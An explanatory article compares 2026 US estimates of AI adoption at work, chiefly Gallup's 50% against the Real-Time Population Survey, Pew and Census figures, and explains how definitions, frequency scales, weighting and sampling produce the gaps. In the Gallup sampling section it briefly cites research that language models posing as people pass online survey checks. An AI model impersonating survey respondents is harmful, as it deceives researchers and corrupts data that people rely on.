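# How Gallup's 50% figure for AI use at work compares with other 2026 estimates

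## What does an AI adoption figure measure?

An AI adoption rate is the share of a stated group, usually workers or firms, that counts as using AI under a survey's own definition. In the United States, polling companies, federal agencies, academic economists and a few businesses with access to spending records publish these rates. Readers use them to judge how far AI has spread through working life since ChatGPT's public launch in late 2022. Within the same few months, one organisation can report that about a fifth of its group uses AI and another that more than three quarters does.

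In February 2026, half of US employees were using AI in their role at least a few times a year, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, written for the polling company Gallup. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, gives 43% of employed adults for the first quarter of 2026. That figure comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) and covers only generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to prompts. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 178* (2025), 21% of workers did at least some of their work with AI.

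*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares two survey estimates of business AI adoption. The estimate was 18% of firms in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) and 78% in the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which goes to executives. The payments company Ramp uses corporate spending data instead, and found that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

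| Source | Adoption rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 50% of employees | February 2026 |
| RPS | 43% of employed adults | First quarter of 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | 21% of workers | September 2025 |
| BTOS | 18% of firms | December 2025 |
| SBU | 78%, with firms weighted by employees | November 2025 |
| Ramp | More than 50% of its business customers | September 2026 |

Survey dates explain a little of the spread. The RPS rate rose by six points between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, so Pew's earlier date might explain about six points of its 29-point gap with Gallup. The rest must come from differences in how the researchers produced their figures.

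### Six choices behind every rate

Gallup, Pew and the RPS economists count people, while the Census Bureau counts businesses. Allen thinks this difference, together with the mix of large and small firms in each sample, is probably the main reason the rates disagree. If six lawyers in a law office of forty use a chatbot, a survey of firms counts the whole office as one adopter, while a survey of workers counts six users out of forty. The surveys of people also differ in whom they cover, though less. The RPS covers employed adults aged 18 to 64, while Gallup covers adults who work full or part time for an organisation, with no upper age limit.

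AI is harder to define because people understand the term differently. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans which type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and 3% search engines. If a poll doesn't define the term, these people are answering about different things. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, adds that some workers use AI inside specialised software without knowing it. A warehouse clerk who has never opened a chatbot, but whose scheduling program runs on machine learning, could honestly answer that they don't use AI.

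The SBU shows how much the adoption rate depends on the definition of AI. The Atlanta Fed showed executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and text generation by large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The adoption rate was 78% for the full list and 54% for language models alone. Both figures come from the same executives in the same month, with the same weighting, so the 24-point difference is due entirely to what the researchers counted as AI.

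An adoption figure also depends on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Gallup asked all 23,717 respondents a single question about how often they used AI at work. According to Kemp, 50% used it at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily. A teacher who has asked a chatbot for quiz questions three times since last summer counts as a user only under the first threshold. Any of the three percentages could accurately be reported as the "share of workers who use AI".

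A large firm has more chances than a small one to clear the threshold for adoption. Allen makes this point without numbers, but an invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose every worker independently had a 5% chance of using AI, and a firm counted as an adopter if it had at least one user. About 10% of two-person firms would then be adopters (1 − 0.95²), compared with more than 99% of hundred-person firms (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), even though workers at both were equally likely to use AI. Real firms are more complicated, and executives may not count one employee's chatbot use as the firm's. Still, this effect could explain part of the gap between large and small firms.

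A fourth choice is the reference period, the span of time a question covers. The Census Bureau asks businesses about the last two weeks. Gallup's answer scale covers a year and beyond, and the RPS question ("Do you use Generative AI for your job?") specifies no period. An accountant who uses a chatbot only in the spring tax season would count as a user if asked in October about the past year, but not if asked about the past two weeks. A longer period can only raise the rate, since everyone who used AI in the past two weeks also used it in the past year. How much it raises the rate depends on how many occasional users there are. In the November 2025 RPS, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job and 35% had done so in the previous week, a difference of about six points.

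How researchers find their respondents matters because the people who are easiest to reach may not be typical. For example, a survey advertised on a software company's website would reach few roofers. Gallup guards against this by using a probability panel, a standing group recruited by random sampling so that each member had a known chance of selection. The Atlanta Fed identifies executives from business records, telephones them to confirm who they are, and does not pay them. These precautions help keep out impostors, who made up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of specific groups, according to earlier research cited in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Ramp does not draw a sample but uses data on its own business customers, who may not resemble American businesses in general.

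The last choice is how to weight the answers. Gallup weights its sample to match the population by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, because some groups reply less often than others. In business surveys, weighting also determines whether the percentage describes firms or workers. A firm-weighted rate counts every firm equally, while an employment-weighted rate counts each firm by its number of employees, which gives roughly the share of workers whose employer uses AI. In a town with nine two-person shops that don't use AI and one 82-person factory that does, the firm-weighted rate is 10% and the employment-weighted rate is 82%.

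American employment is similarly concentrated in large firms. According to Allen's note, firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of all firms but account for 56% of employment. They are also the most likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) computes both rates from a single round of Census Bureau answers and gets 18% when weighted by firm and 32% when weighted by employment. Changing the weighting alone raises the rate by 14 percentage points, but the result is still far below the executives' 78%.

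### Sampling error and the other errors

Pollsters usually publish a margin of error beside a result, and it is easy to read this as a statement of how wrong the result might be. It covers only sampling error: the luck of having drawn these particular respondents and not others. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p say yes, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

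This comes to about 0.6 percentage points when p is one half and n is 23,717. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reported a margin of ±0.9 points for Gallup's February survey, which is the margin for a simple random sample about half that size. Weighting usually causes this loss of precision, because it counts some respondents more than others. Even so, ±0.9 is much smaller than the differences in the table. Pew's margin was ±1.4 points for all 8,750 adults in its survey, and would be somewhat wider for the 5,010 workers behind the 21%. Sampling error cannot explain the 29-point gap between Gallup and Pew with samples this large. It probably doesn't explain the seven-point gap between Gallup and the RPS either, since the RPS's AI questions typically get 5,000 to 6,000 responses.

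A larger sample would therefore leave most of the difference between the rates in place. Some of that difference isn't error. If Gallup counts the teacher with three quizzes and another pollster doesn't, both may have measured exactly what they set out to measure. Error enters when respondents understand a question differently than the pollster intended, when the survey can't reach part of the group it is supposed to describe, or when the people who reply differ from those who don't. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, the page where the company tracks its results, warns that question wording and practical difficulties can introduce error or bias on top of sampling error.

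The measured rate of AI adoption can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the adoption rate rose from 10% to 17%, according to Goldschlag. A little of that may be real growth, because some weeks passed between the last old question and the first new one, but the earlier trend gave no reason to expect a seven-point rise. The old wording had also made comparisons with Europe harder. Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms had seemed to find the reverse. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the contradiction to the questions, since the main European survey asks about uses, such as marketing, that the old American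 wording left out.

On October 19, 2026, following an executive order, the Census Bureau began using "Super Intelligence or SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in its question, adding in brackets that this was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, published the old and new wordings and wondered whether the change would affect the results. It seems to have had some effect. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that the share of businesses answering "do not know" rose afterwards. That share had been 10 or 11% at the end of 2025. The name may not be the only cause, because the examples in the new question also differ from those the Bureau announced in December 2025. Either way, it seems unlikely that businesses suddenly became less sure of what software they run.

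Coverage and nonresponse problems are harder to demonstrate because the evidence would have to come from those missing from the data. Some of the gaps in Ramp's data are known. The St. Louis Fed points out that Ramp's records leave out free tools and AI features built into other software. For the Census Bureau, the concern is nonresponse. It draws on a list of 1.2 million employer businesses, but only about 10 to 15% of those it contacts reply, according to Goldschlag. Suppose that 12% reply and that 18% of those use AI. If none of the firms that didn't reply used AI, the true rate among all the firms contacted would be about 2%, and if all of them did, it would be about 90%. Nobody believes either extreme, but rejecting them depends on assuming that the firms that didn't reply resemble the ones that did. Sending out more questionnaires at the same response rate would not test that assumption.

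Respondents may also misreport their AI use. Allen suggests that people had a reason to hide it in the early days of chatbots, when companies worried about security, and that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. This would raise the figures for executives especially. It is a plausible guess, but Allen does not estimate the size of the effect.

### The range in 2024 and since

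In *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, Crane, Green and Soto (2025) reviewed the 16 existing surveys for the Federal Reserve Board, with results up to mid-2024. Adoption ranged from 5% to about 40% among firms and from 20% to 40% among workers, with much higher rates in some occupations, such as computer programming. They concluded that measurement explained part of the differences, but they put more weight on the fast rise in adoption in every series they could follow over time.

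The levels in the review are now out of date. The range has moved up and, in percentage points, widened. The workers' rates in the table run from 21% to 50%, a spread of 29 points, compared with the 20 that Crane and colleagues found. The two business surveys give 18% and 78%, a spread of 60 points compared with 35, although one rate is weighted by firm and the other by employment. Yotzov and colleagues mention an even higher figure, 88% of organisations for 2025, from the consulting firm McKinsey.

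The ratio between the highest and lowest business estimates has fallen. The highest rate in the 2024 review was about eight times the lowest, whereas 78% is a little over four times 18%. Yotzov and colleagues write that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, but the studies they list go back to a 2019 survey that found a 3% rate, so their comparison reflects several years of growth as well as differences in method. The low end has kept rising since, and the Census Bureau's rate had reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the Bureau's data.

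## What did Gallup ask in February 2026, and who answered?

Between February 4 and 19, 2026, 23,717 American workers filled in a web questionnaire for Gallup. They were aged 18 and over and worked full or part time for organisations, according to *‘I don’t need help’*, an Associated Press story on the poll (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026). This probably excludes freelancers with no employer.

Gallup surveyed only members of its panel, whom it had recruited at random, so AI enthusiasts could not sign up just to take part. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, cites work by Westwood showing that language models posing as people can pass the standard checks in online surveys at very high rates, and argues that this makes random recruitment more valuable. Makridis works for Gallup, among other institutions, and is hardly neutral about its panel. Still, random recruitment limits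 the problem, because a panel member who has a chatbot fill in the questionnaire spoils only one response, whereas one person could submit hundreds of automated responses to a survey with open sign-up.

The web format may also have pushed Gallup's rate up, because people who seldom go online are less likely to fill in a web questionnaire and probably use less AI. Gallup corrects part of this by weighting its respondents to match the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. If graduates made up 60% of respondents but 40% of the population, each graduate would count as two thirds of a person (40/60) and everyone else as one and a half (60/40). But two 60-year-old warehouse workers with the same schooling would be weighted alike even if one likes computers and the other avoids them.

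### One question, seven answers

Respondents first read a definition saying that AI "is when a computer does or enhances a task" that a person normally performs. Gallup then asked "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role", as Makridis transcribes it. Respondents chose one of seven answers, which Gallup uses to classify them as users or non-users.

| Answer | How Gallup counts it | Share, February 2026 |
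|---|---|---|
| Daily | Frequent user | 13% |
| A few times a week | Frequent user | 15% |
| A few times a month, or a few times a year | User, but not a frequent one | 22% |
| Once a year, less often than once a year, or never | Not a user | 50% |

Gallup publishes the running totals of 13%, 28% and 50%, and the other shares come from subtracting one total from the next. The third row's 22 points (50 − 28) represent more than two fifths of Gallup's AI users. Makridis finds almost the same split among workers aged 20 to 65 in the first quarter of 2026, with about 27% using AI frequently and 21% occasionally.

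Occasional users are also the most likely to change their answers. Makridis followed the same workers from one survey to the next between 2023 and early 2026. Of those who had chosen one of the two middle answers, 55% did so again in the next survey, 28% had moved up to frequent use, and the rest had dropped below Gallup's cutoff. Of the frequent users, 77% were still frequent users in the next survey and 7% had dropped below the cutoff. Some of this movement must reflect real changes in use, but some may come from people whose habits hadn't changed, since few people could say with confidence whether they did something once or three times last year.

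Gallup counts employees as AI users if they answer "a few times a year" or more often, but not if they answer "once a year", so a worker who tried a chatbot once last spring and gave up is a non-user. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 46% of employees were users and 49% answered "never", according to Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*. That leaves about 5% who used AI once a year or less. If that share was similar in February, about 45% of employees never used AI in their role, and counting everyone else as a user would have raised the rate from 50% to about 55%.

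The scale has no option for "once a week". A bookkeeper who has a chatbot draft one email every Friday must choose between "a few times a week", which is too often, and "a few times a month", which is closer. Gallup doesn't count people who choose the second as frequent users, so the 28% probably understates the share of employees who use AI in a typical week.

The definition of AI is so broad that, taken literally, it covers a pocket calculator, since people used to add up figures themselves. Few respondents probably read it that way, or far more than half would have counted as users. But the definition does include tools other than chatbots. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) reported that a little over six in ten employees who used AI at work named chatbots or virtual assistants among their tools, followed by writing and editing tools at 36% and coding assistants at 14%. So more than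 a third of users did not name a chatbot. Many of them may still have used generative AI in another form, such as a writing tool, so this doesn't show how much Gallup's rate would fall under a narrower definition.

The question also covers AI use that the employer doesn't know about. A paralegal who summarises contracts with a personal chatbot account is using AI in their role, even if the law firm has never bought any AI tools.

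### How the press retold the 50%

Some press coverage left out how little AI use it takes to be counted in the 50%. Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* opens with "Half of Americans now use artificial intelligence at work", which omits the frequency and refers to Americans in general instead of employees. Only about six in ten American adults have a job, so half of employees is closer to three in ten adults. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* correctly refers to employees but also gives no frequency for the 50%, though it adds that 28% use AI daily or weekly.

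Half of employees "now use" AI at work, but the February figure for daily use was 13%. Saying that "half of workers use AI daily" would overstate daily use almost fourfold.

*AI at Work, Quantified* makes a subtler change by reporting that half of workers used AI "at least a few times last year". Gallup asked how often people use AI at work, not how many times they used it in 2025. An employee who got their first AI tool in January 2026 and used it every day could truthfully answer "daily" in February without having used AI at work in 2025.

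### The margin of error

The poll's precision depends on how many people answered and how unevenly the weights count them. The fraction of the workforce sampled makes almost no difference, though one reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article dismissed the poll as "effectively irrelevant" because its sample is such a small part of a workforce of more than 135 million. Adjusting for that fraction means multiplying the margin of error by √(1 − n/N), where n is the sample size and N is the population size. Here that factor is 0.9999.

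The reported margin of ±0.9 points, which O'Brien and Sanders also give, compares with ±0.64 for a simple random sample of the same size. Statisticians describe the loss of precision with the design effect, which is the square of the ratio between the two margins:

design effect = (0.90 / 0.64)² ≈ 2.0

Because ±0.9 is a rounded figure, the true value could lie anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2.

If unequal weights are the only cause of the loss, the design effect is roughly the average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight. In the example with too many graduates, this comes to 1.17, a modest loss. The weights must be much more uneven to reach 2, as when four fifths of the respondents count as half a person each and the remaining fifth count as three people each. The result then depends heavily on a few hard-to-reach groups, so it varies more with who happens to answer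 from those groups.

The margin for the AI question itself may be wider than ±0.9, because not everyone in the survey may have answered it. Makridis writes that roughly 10,000 people answer Gallup's AI questions each quarter. That may be on the low side, since the paper's 78,939 observations, spread over six surveys, average about 13,000. With 10,000 answers and a design effect of 2, the margin at 50% would be

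1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) ≈ 0.014, or ±1.4 points.

Even this wider margin is too small to explain the gaps between surveys. The margin on a difference between two independent surveys is √(a² + b²), where a and b are their separate margins. If the RPS is treated as a random sample of 5,000 with the same design effect, its margin is about ±1.9 points, and the margin on its seven-point difference from Gallup is about ±2.4 points. The same calculation for Pew gives about ±2 points on a 29-point difference.

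The margin does matter for smaller groups. An industry with 500 respondents would have a margin of about ±6 points at the same design effect. Any AI use in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 64% in finance, 63% in colleges and universities and 62% in professional services. These differences are too small to show which of the three used AI the most.

### Differences by industry and job level

Some differences between groups are larger. Kemp gives these rates for the fourth quarter of 2025, one survey before the 50% result. "Remote-capable" jobs are those that employees say they could reasonably do from home, whether or not they do.

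| Group | Any use | Frequent use | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 46% | 26% | 12% |
| Technology | 77% | 57% | 31% |
| Professional services | 62% | 36% | 16% |
| Retail | 33% | 19% | 10% |
| Remote-capable jobs | 66% | 40% | 19% |
| Other jobs | 32% | 17% | 7% |

Gaps in AI use between groups of workers look wider when only frequent use is counted. Technology workers were 2.3 times as likely as retail workers to use AI at all, but three times as likely to use it frequently. Makridis's data for early 2026 show a similar pattern by household income. Nearly 46% of workers in households with incomes of at least $180,000 a year used AI frequently, compared with about 19% in households below $48,000. The differences between income groups were much smaller for occasional use.

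About 81% of people in computing and mathematics used AI in early 2026 (57% frequently and 24% occasionally), compared with fewer than 25% in transport and moving jobs (under 15% frequently and under 10% occasionally). The 50% figure is an average across occupations with these very different rates of use.

Gallup's listed weighting targets do not include occupation or industry. If office workers are more willing than roofers to fill in web surveys, and weighting by education doesn't fully correct for this, the weighted sample will contain too many of the people who use AI most.

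The table gives a way to estimate how much this could matter. Let r be the share of remote-capable jobs in Gallup's weighted sample. Then

66r + 32(1 − r) = 46

and r is about 41%. The same value of r also reproduces the totals for frequent and daily use, which is reassuring. If the true share in the workforce were 31%, ten points lower, any use would fall by only 3.4 points. To lower the rate by seven points, the distance between Gallup and the RPS, the true share would have to be about 20%, half of what the sample implies. That seems too large an error for a survey that weights by education. And changing the mix of the two groups could never bring Gallup down to Pew's 21%, because even employees in the other jobs were at 32%.

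Gallup has published rates of frequent AI use by job level both for employees whose organisations make AI tools available and for employees in all organisations. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace*, which uses the February survey, gives rates for the first group. In that group, 67% of leaders used AI frequently, as did 52% of managers, 50% of project managers and 46% of individual contributors, meaning staff who don't manage others. All four rates are far above the 28% for employees overall because they exclude organisations that don't make AI tools available. Across all organisations, the rate for individual contributors in early 2026 was in the low 20s, according to Makridis, or about half the 46% in Kemp's article.

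Kemp attributes managers' and leaders' higher use of AI partly to their work, which involves more writing, planning and analysis at a desk. Among people who had AI available but didn't use it, 46% preferred to keep working as they do now, 43% were ethically opposed to AI, and 39% didn't believe it could help with their work. Respondents could evidently give more than one reason.

### A second Gallup survey with the same 28%

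Gallup also took part in a separate survey in early 2026, the American Job Quality Study, with the non-profit Jobs for the Future and the Families & Workers Fund. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of employees in that survey said they used AI at least weekly and 54% said they hadn't used it at work. The 28% figure is identical to Gallup's February rate for frequent use and, to some extent, confirms it.

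The two measures are less alike than they look, because "at least weekly" includes people who use AI only once a week and "a few times a week" does not. If everything else had been equal, the Job Quality Study should have found a higher rate.

Its sample was different too. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) describes more than 17,000 workers, over 11,000 of whom had also taken part the year before. They included people without a W-2, the tax form American employers give their staff, such as contractors and other independent workers. According to Jobs for the Future's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), the first round, in 2025, covered ages 18 to 75, while Gallup's quarterly survey has no upper age limit. Chalfant reports the 28% for "employees", which may or may not include the independent workers.

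The two surveys disagree at the lower end of the scale. If 54% of people in the Job Quality Study hadn't used AI at work, at most 46% had, including those who had tried it once. Gallup's quarterly survey found 50% without counting people who had tried it once, and would have found about 55% with them. The nine-point gap is too large to be sampling error in surveys of this size.

Independent workers are unlikely to explain the gap. To bring 55% down to 46%, they would have to make up about a sixth of the sample and use no AI at all. The format of the questions is a more plausible cause. Someone who has just read a broad definition of AI and then sees "a few times a year" among the answers may remember a use they would have forgotten if asked only whether they had used AI at work. This would increase the number of rare users counted but barely change the number of regular users, which is the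 pattern in the two surveys. This explanation is still a guess, because the surveys differ in other ways and nobody has asked the same people both questions.

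## Why does the Real-Time Population Survey find fewer AI users than Gallup but more weekly ones?

In February 2026, 43.4% of employed adults in the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) used generative AI for their job, while Gallup's figure for AI use at work was 50%. Growth in AI use can't explain the 6.6-point gap, because both surveys were done that month, and the samples are too large for sampling error to explain it. But the RPS figure for weekly use is higher than Gallup's. In late 2025, 35% of workers in the RPS had used generative AI in the previous week, while 26% of the employees Gallup surveyed used AI a few times a week or more.

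The difference in weekly use comes mostly from the surveys' different definitions of "weekly". The gap in total users is harder to explain, because some known differences between the surveys should have made the RPS figure higher than Gallup's.

### How the RPS finds and questions its respondents

The RPS, a survey that takes about ten minutes, began in April 2020 to follow the labour market during the pandemic, according to *Generative AI in the Labor Market* by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025). The economists added questions about generative AI in August 2024 and have run the survey every quarter since.

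The Real-Time Population Survey draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of about 15 million people who signed up online with the survey company Qualtrics. Gallup recruits its panel members at random. According to Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Qualtrics respondents receive 30 to 50% of the $5.50 paid for each completed survey, or $1.65 to $2.75.

Qualtrics targets its invitations so that the sample roughly matches the population by age, education, income and other traits. It drops people who finish in less than half the typical time or won't promise to give their best answers. Staff then remove suspicious-looking responses, usually around 10% of the total.

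The economists correct the remaining imbalances with weights, in much more detail than most pollsters do. The appendix to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, describes 295 categories in which the weighted sample has to match the Current Population Survey (CPS), which Gallup also weights to. These categories include occupation, which is not among Gallup's listed targets. The correction matters because, before weighting, 27% of employed respondents in late 2024 had no education beyond high school, compared with 33% in the CPS.

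The weighted sample also matches official data on earnings and industry fairly well, although the economists did not weight by either. It matches less well on college subject. Graduates in computing, mathematics and statistics are the most over-represented, and they are presumably among the most likely to use AI.

Respondents first read a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples. Employed respondents then answer yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In the working-paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) explain that they copied the form of a 1984 CPS question, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?", to compare the spread of AI with that of personal computers. Respondents who say they use generative AI for their job then report how many days they used it in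 the previous week and for how long.

Before August 2025, the economists first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and anyone who said no skipped the rest. In an experiment, they then sent a random group straight to the questions about use, where people could say they had never heard of generative AI only as a reason for not using it. In that group, 88.4% had heard of it, compared with 79.6% of those who got the old sequence. Bick and colleagues suspect that some people denied having heard of it because they guessed that a "no" would mean fewer questions, which would be reasonable given that the whole survey paid about two dollars.

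Reported use was also higher without the opening question, so the economists raised their 2024 figures by 5 to 6 points. Use at work was 26.5% for August and November 2024 combined in the working paper, but is 33% for August and 31% for November in the current series. The opening question had lowered the rate by almost as much as the gap with Gallup.

### Five possible reasons for the 6.6-point gap

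| Difference between the surveys | Effect on Gallup's rate relative to the RPS | Can it be quantified? |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup counts all AI, the RPS only generative AI | Raises it | Not directly |
| Gallup offers a frequency scale, the RPS a yes or no | Raises it | Indirectly |
| Gallup includes workers over 64 | Lowers it | Roughly |
| The RPS includes the self-employed | Unclear | An upper limit only |
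| The RPS uses an opt-in panel | Probably lowers it | No |

An insurance clerk who never uses a chatbot, but whose claims software flags suspicious cases, could count as an AI user in Gallup's survey but not in the RPS. Nobody has tested both definitions on the same people, so the size of this effect is unknown. If 13% of Gallup's users (6.6 of the 50 percentage points) used only non-generative AI, that would explain the whole gap. This is possible, since more than a third of Gallup's users in 2025 didn't name a chatbot among their tools. But the RPS also counts generative features inside other software, such as Microsoft Copilot, so both surveys would have counted many of those people as users.

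Industry figures give some support to the idea that the surveys' different definitions explain the gap. Allen reports that the RPS rates in November 2025 were 63% in finance and 62% in professional services. Gallup's rates for the same quarter were 64% and 62%, so there is almost no gap in these two office-based industries. The overall gap would then have to come from other workplaces, perhaps shops, hospitals and warehouses, where more of the AI that people encounter may be something other than a chatbot. However, the RPS has only a few hundred respondents per industry, so the close match could be chance.

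The yes-or-no question should lower the RPS rate, because "Do you use" sounds like a question about a habit. A plumber who had a chatbot write two difficult letters to customers last year could honestly say no, but could easily choose "a few times a year" on Gallup's scale. The RPS economists have not tested a frequency scale against their own question, so the only evidence is how often each survey's users say they use AI.

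Age works in the opposite direction. Older workers use AI less, so Gallup's rate would probably be higher if it stopped at 64 as the RPS does. The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*, which reports on its 2025 household survey, found that 13% of workers aged 60 and over used generative AI for their job, about half the 25% for all workers. Suppose that people over 64 are 7% of Gallup's workers and use AI at half the overall rate. Without them, Gallup's figure would be

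(50 − 0.07 × 25) / 0.93 ≈ 52%

and the gap with the RPS would grow by about two points. This is only a rough estimate. Makridis's figures for workers aged 20 to 65, which come from Gallup's own data, add up to about 48%, so other choices about whom to include seem to matter as much as the age limit.

The RPS follows the CPS definition of employment, which includes the self-employed, while Gallup surveys people who work for organisations. If a tenth of the RPS workers were self-employed and none of them used AI, the rate among the others would be 48.2% (43.4 / 0.9), still below Gallup's, so the self-employed can't account for the whole gap. Leaving them out might even lower the RPS rate and widen the gap. The Federal Reserve found that 30% of employees who usually decide how to do their tasks used generative AI, compared with 20% of those with less control, and self-employed people usually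 have a lot of control over their tasks.

### Does the opt-in panel attract AI users?

People who sign up to take online surveys for money may be more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age, education and occupation, and weighting wouldn't correct for that. If the panel has this bias, it raises the RPS rate and narrows the gap with Gallup.

Bick and colleagues checked their results by asking a different online panel the same questions in December 2024. The rate of use at work was 27.1%, compared with 26.5% in the RPS before the later correction, so the result is unlikely to be due to something peculiar to Qualtrics. But both panels were commercial and online, so any bias shared by such panels would have affected both figures.

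The economists also compared their figures with a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by postal address and included those without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of Pew's respondents aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT. The RPS initially found 29% using it later that year, but correcting for the opening question raised that figure to about 32%, further from Pew's. Some of the difference must be growth over the six to nine months between the surveys, though Pew's "ever used" is the broader measure.

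The Federal Reserve's household survey is a harder test, because it also uses a randomly recruited panel and its question is based on the one in the RPS. It found that a quarter of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous month. In the November 2025 RPS, 35.2% of workers had done so in a single week. The RPS share for a whole month must be at least that high, which puts it at least ten points above the Federal Reserve's.

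Perhaps two of those points come from the older workers whom the Federal Reserve includes. The Federal Reserve also told respondents not to count AI results in search engines. The RPS definition lacks that instruction, so some of its respondents may have counted them. The RPS's opt-in panel could account for much of the rest. But random recruitment doesn't reliably produce low figures, since Gallup's randomly recruited panel gave 46% in late 2025. The RPS figure falls between Gallup's and the Federal Reserve's.

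If the panel and the age limit raise the RPS rate, the definition of AI and the form of the question must account for more than 6.6 points.

### Different meanings of weekly use

Gallup and the RPS economists both measured frequency in late 2025. Gallup's survey that autumn covered more than 22,000 workers, as Fortune (2026) reported.

| Measure | RPS, November 2025 | Gallup, fourth quarter of 2025 |
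|---|---|---|
| Any use | 40.7% | 46% |
| Weekly use | 35.2% (at least once last week) | 26% (a few times a week or more) |
| Daily use | 12% (every workday last week) | 12% |
| Weekly users as a share of all users | 86% | 57% |

In the last row, nearly all AI users in the RPS are weekly users, but little more than half of Gallup's are frequent users. Most of this gap comes from how the surveys classify people who use AI about once a week. The RPS counts them as weekly users, but Gallup's scale has no "once a week" option, so most of them probably aren't counted as frequent users.

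The RPS economists recorded enough detail in November 2024 to show how many people this affects. That month 31.0% of workers used generative AI for their job, and they divided as follows:

- 4.6% had not used it in the previous week
- 7.7% had used it on one day
- 9.6% had used it on several days, but not every workday
- 9.1% had used it every workday

People who used generative AI on more than one day in the previous week come closest to Gallup's frequent users. They were 18.7% of workers (9.6 + 9.1), or 60% of all users, close to Gallup's 57%. They were also 71% of those who had used it in the previous week. If that share still held a year later, about 25% of workers in November 2025 used generative AI on more than one day a week (0.71 × 35.2), compared with Gallup's 26%, which would eliminate the RPS's apparent lead in weekly use.

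The match isn't exact, because someone who used a chatbot four times on Monday and not again that week used it "a few times" but on only one day. The RPS question is also about one particular week, when a worker may have been unusually busy or on holiday, while Gallup's respondents describe what they consider normal. These differences could make either survey's figure higher than the other's, and they are unlikely to produce a gap of nine points.

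The meaning of "weekly" doesn't explain why the RPS has so few infrequent users. In November 2025, only 5.5% of workers said they used generative AI for their job but hadn't in the previous week (40.7 − 35.2). In Gallup's survey, 20% used AI a few times a month or a few times a year (46 − 26). Some of them must have used it in any given week, because someone who uses AI two or three times a month uses it in roughly half of all weeks, and someone who uses it four times a year does so in about one week out of 13.

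If all of Gallup's occasional users were in the "few times a month" group, about 10% of workers would be users who hadn't used AI in the previous week. If half of them were in the "few times a year" group, it would be about 14%. These estimates are 4 to 9 points above the RPS figure of 5.5%. The surveys' rates for any use differed by 5.3 points that quarter, so the shortage of rare users in the RPS is large enough to account for that difference.

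This suggests that the yes-or-no question is the main cause. The two surveys find the same rate of daily use and nearly the same rate of use on several days a week, so Gallup's additional users are almost all occasional ones. They are the people most likely to answer "no" when asked if they use AI and "a few times a year" when asked how often. If the definition of AI were more important, Gallup should also have found a larger share of frequent users, because AI built into scheduling or claims software tends to be part of someone's daily work.

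This argument has two weak points. If the opt-in panel has too many enthusiasts, they could be offsetting a drop in frequent users caused by the narrower definition. And in professional services, where 26% of the employees Gallup surveyed were occasional users, a yes-or-no question should have noticeably lowered the RPS rate but didn't, though the sample there is small. An experiment that gave each set of questions to a random half of one panel could separate the effects.

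### How much work AI assists, and how much time it saves

By May 2026, 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their job, according to Bick and colleagues. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that, in the same RPS wave, generative AI assisted with only 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2% of them.

Time counts as assisted only while the worker is actively using the tool. If a lawyer spends ten minutes getting a chatbot to summarise a contract and two hours negotiating based on the summary, only the ten minutes count. Respondents say on how many workdays they used generative AI in the previous week and choose a range for the time they spent using it on such a day. The economists combine these answers with the hours each person worked to estimate the assisted time.

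The ranges allow widely different estimates of how much work time involves generative AI. Bick and colleagues give the example of someone who worked 40 hours over five days and used generative AI on several of them, for 15 to 60 minutes a day. That could mean anything from 15 minutes on two days (1.3% of the person's hours) to an hour on four days (10%). Across all workers in November 2024, the lower and upper limits were 1.3% and 5.4% of work hours.

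In the published paper, the economists use the midpoint between each worker's upper and lower limits. If the 6.3% for May 2026 is also a midpoint, and the ratio between the limits hasn't changed, the true share could be between about 2.4% and 10%.

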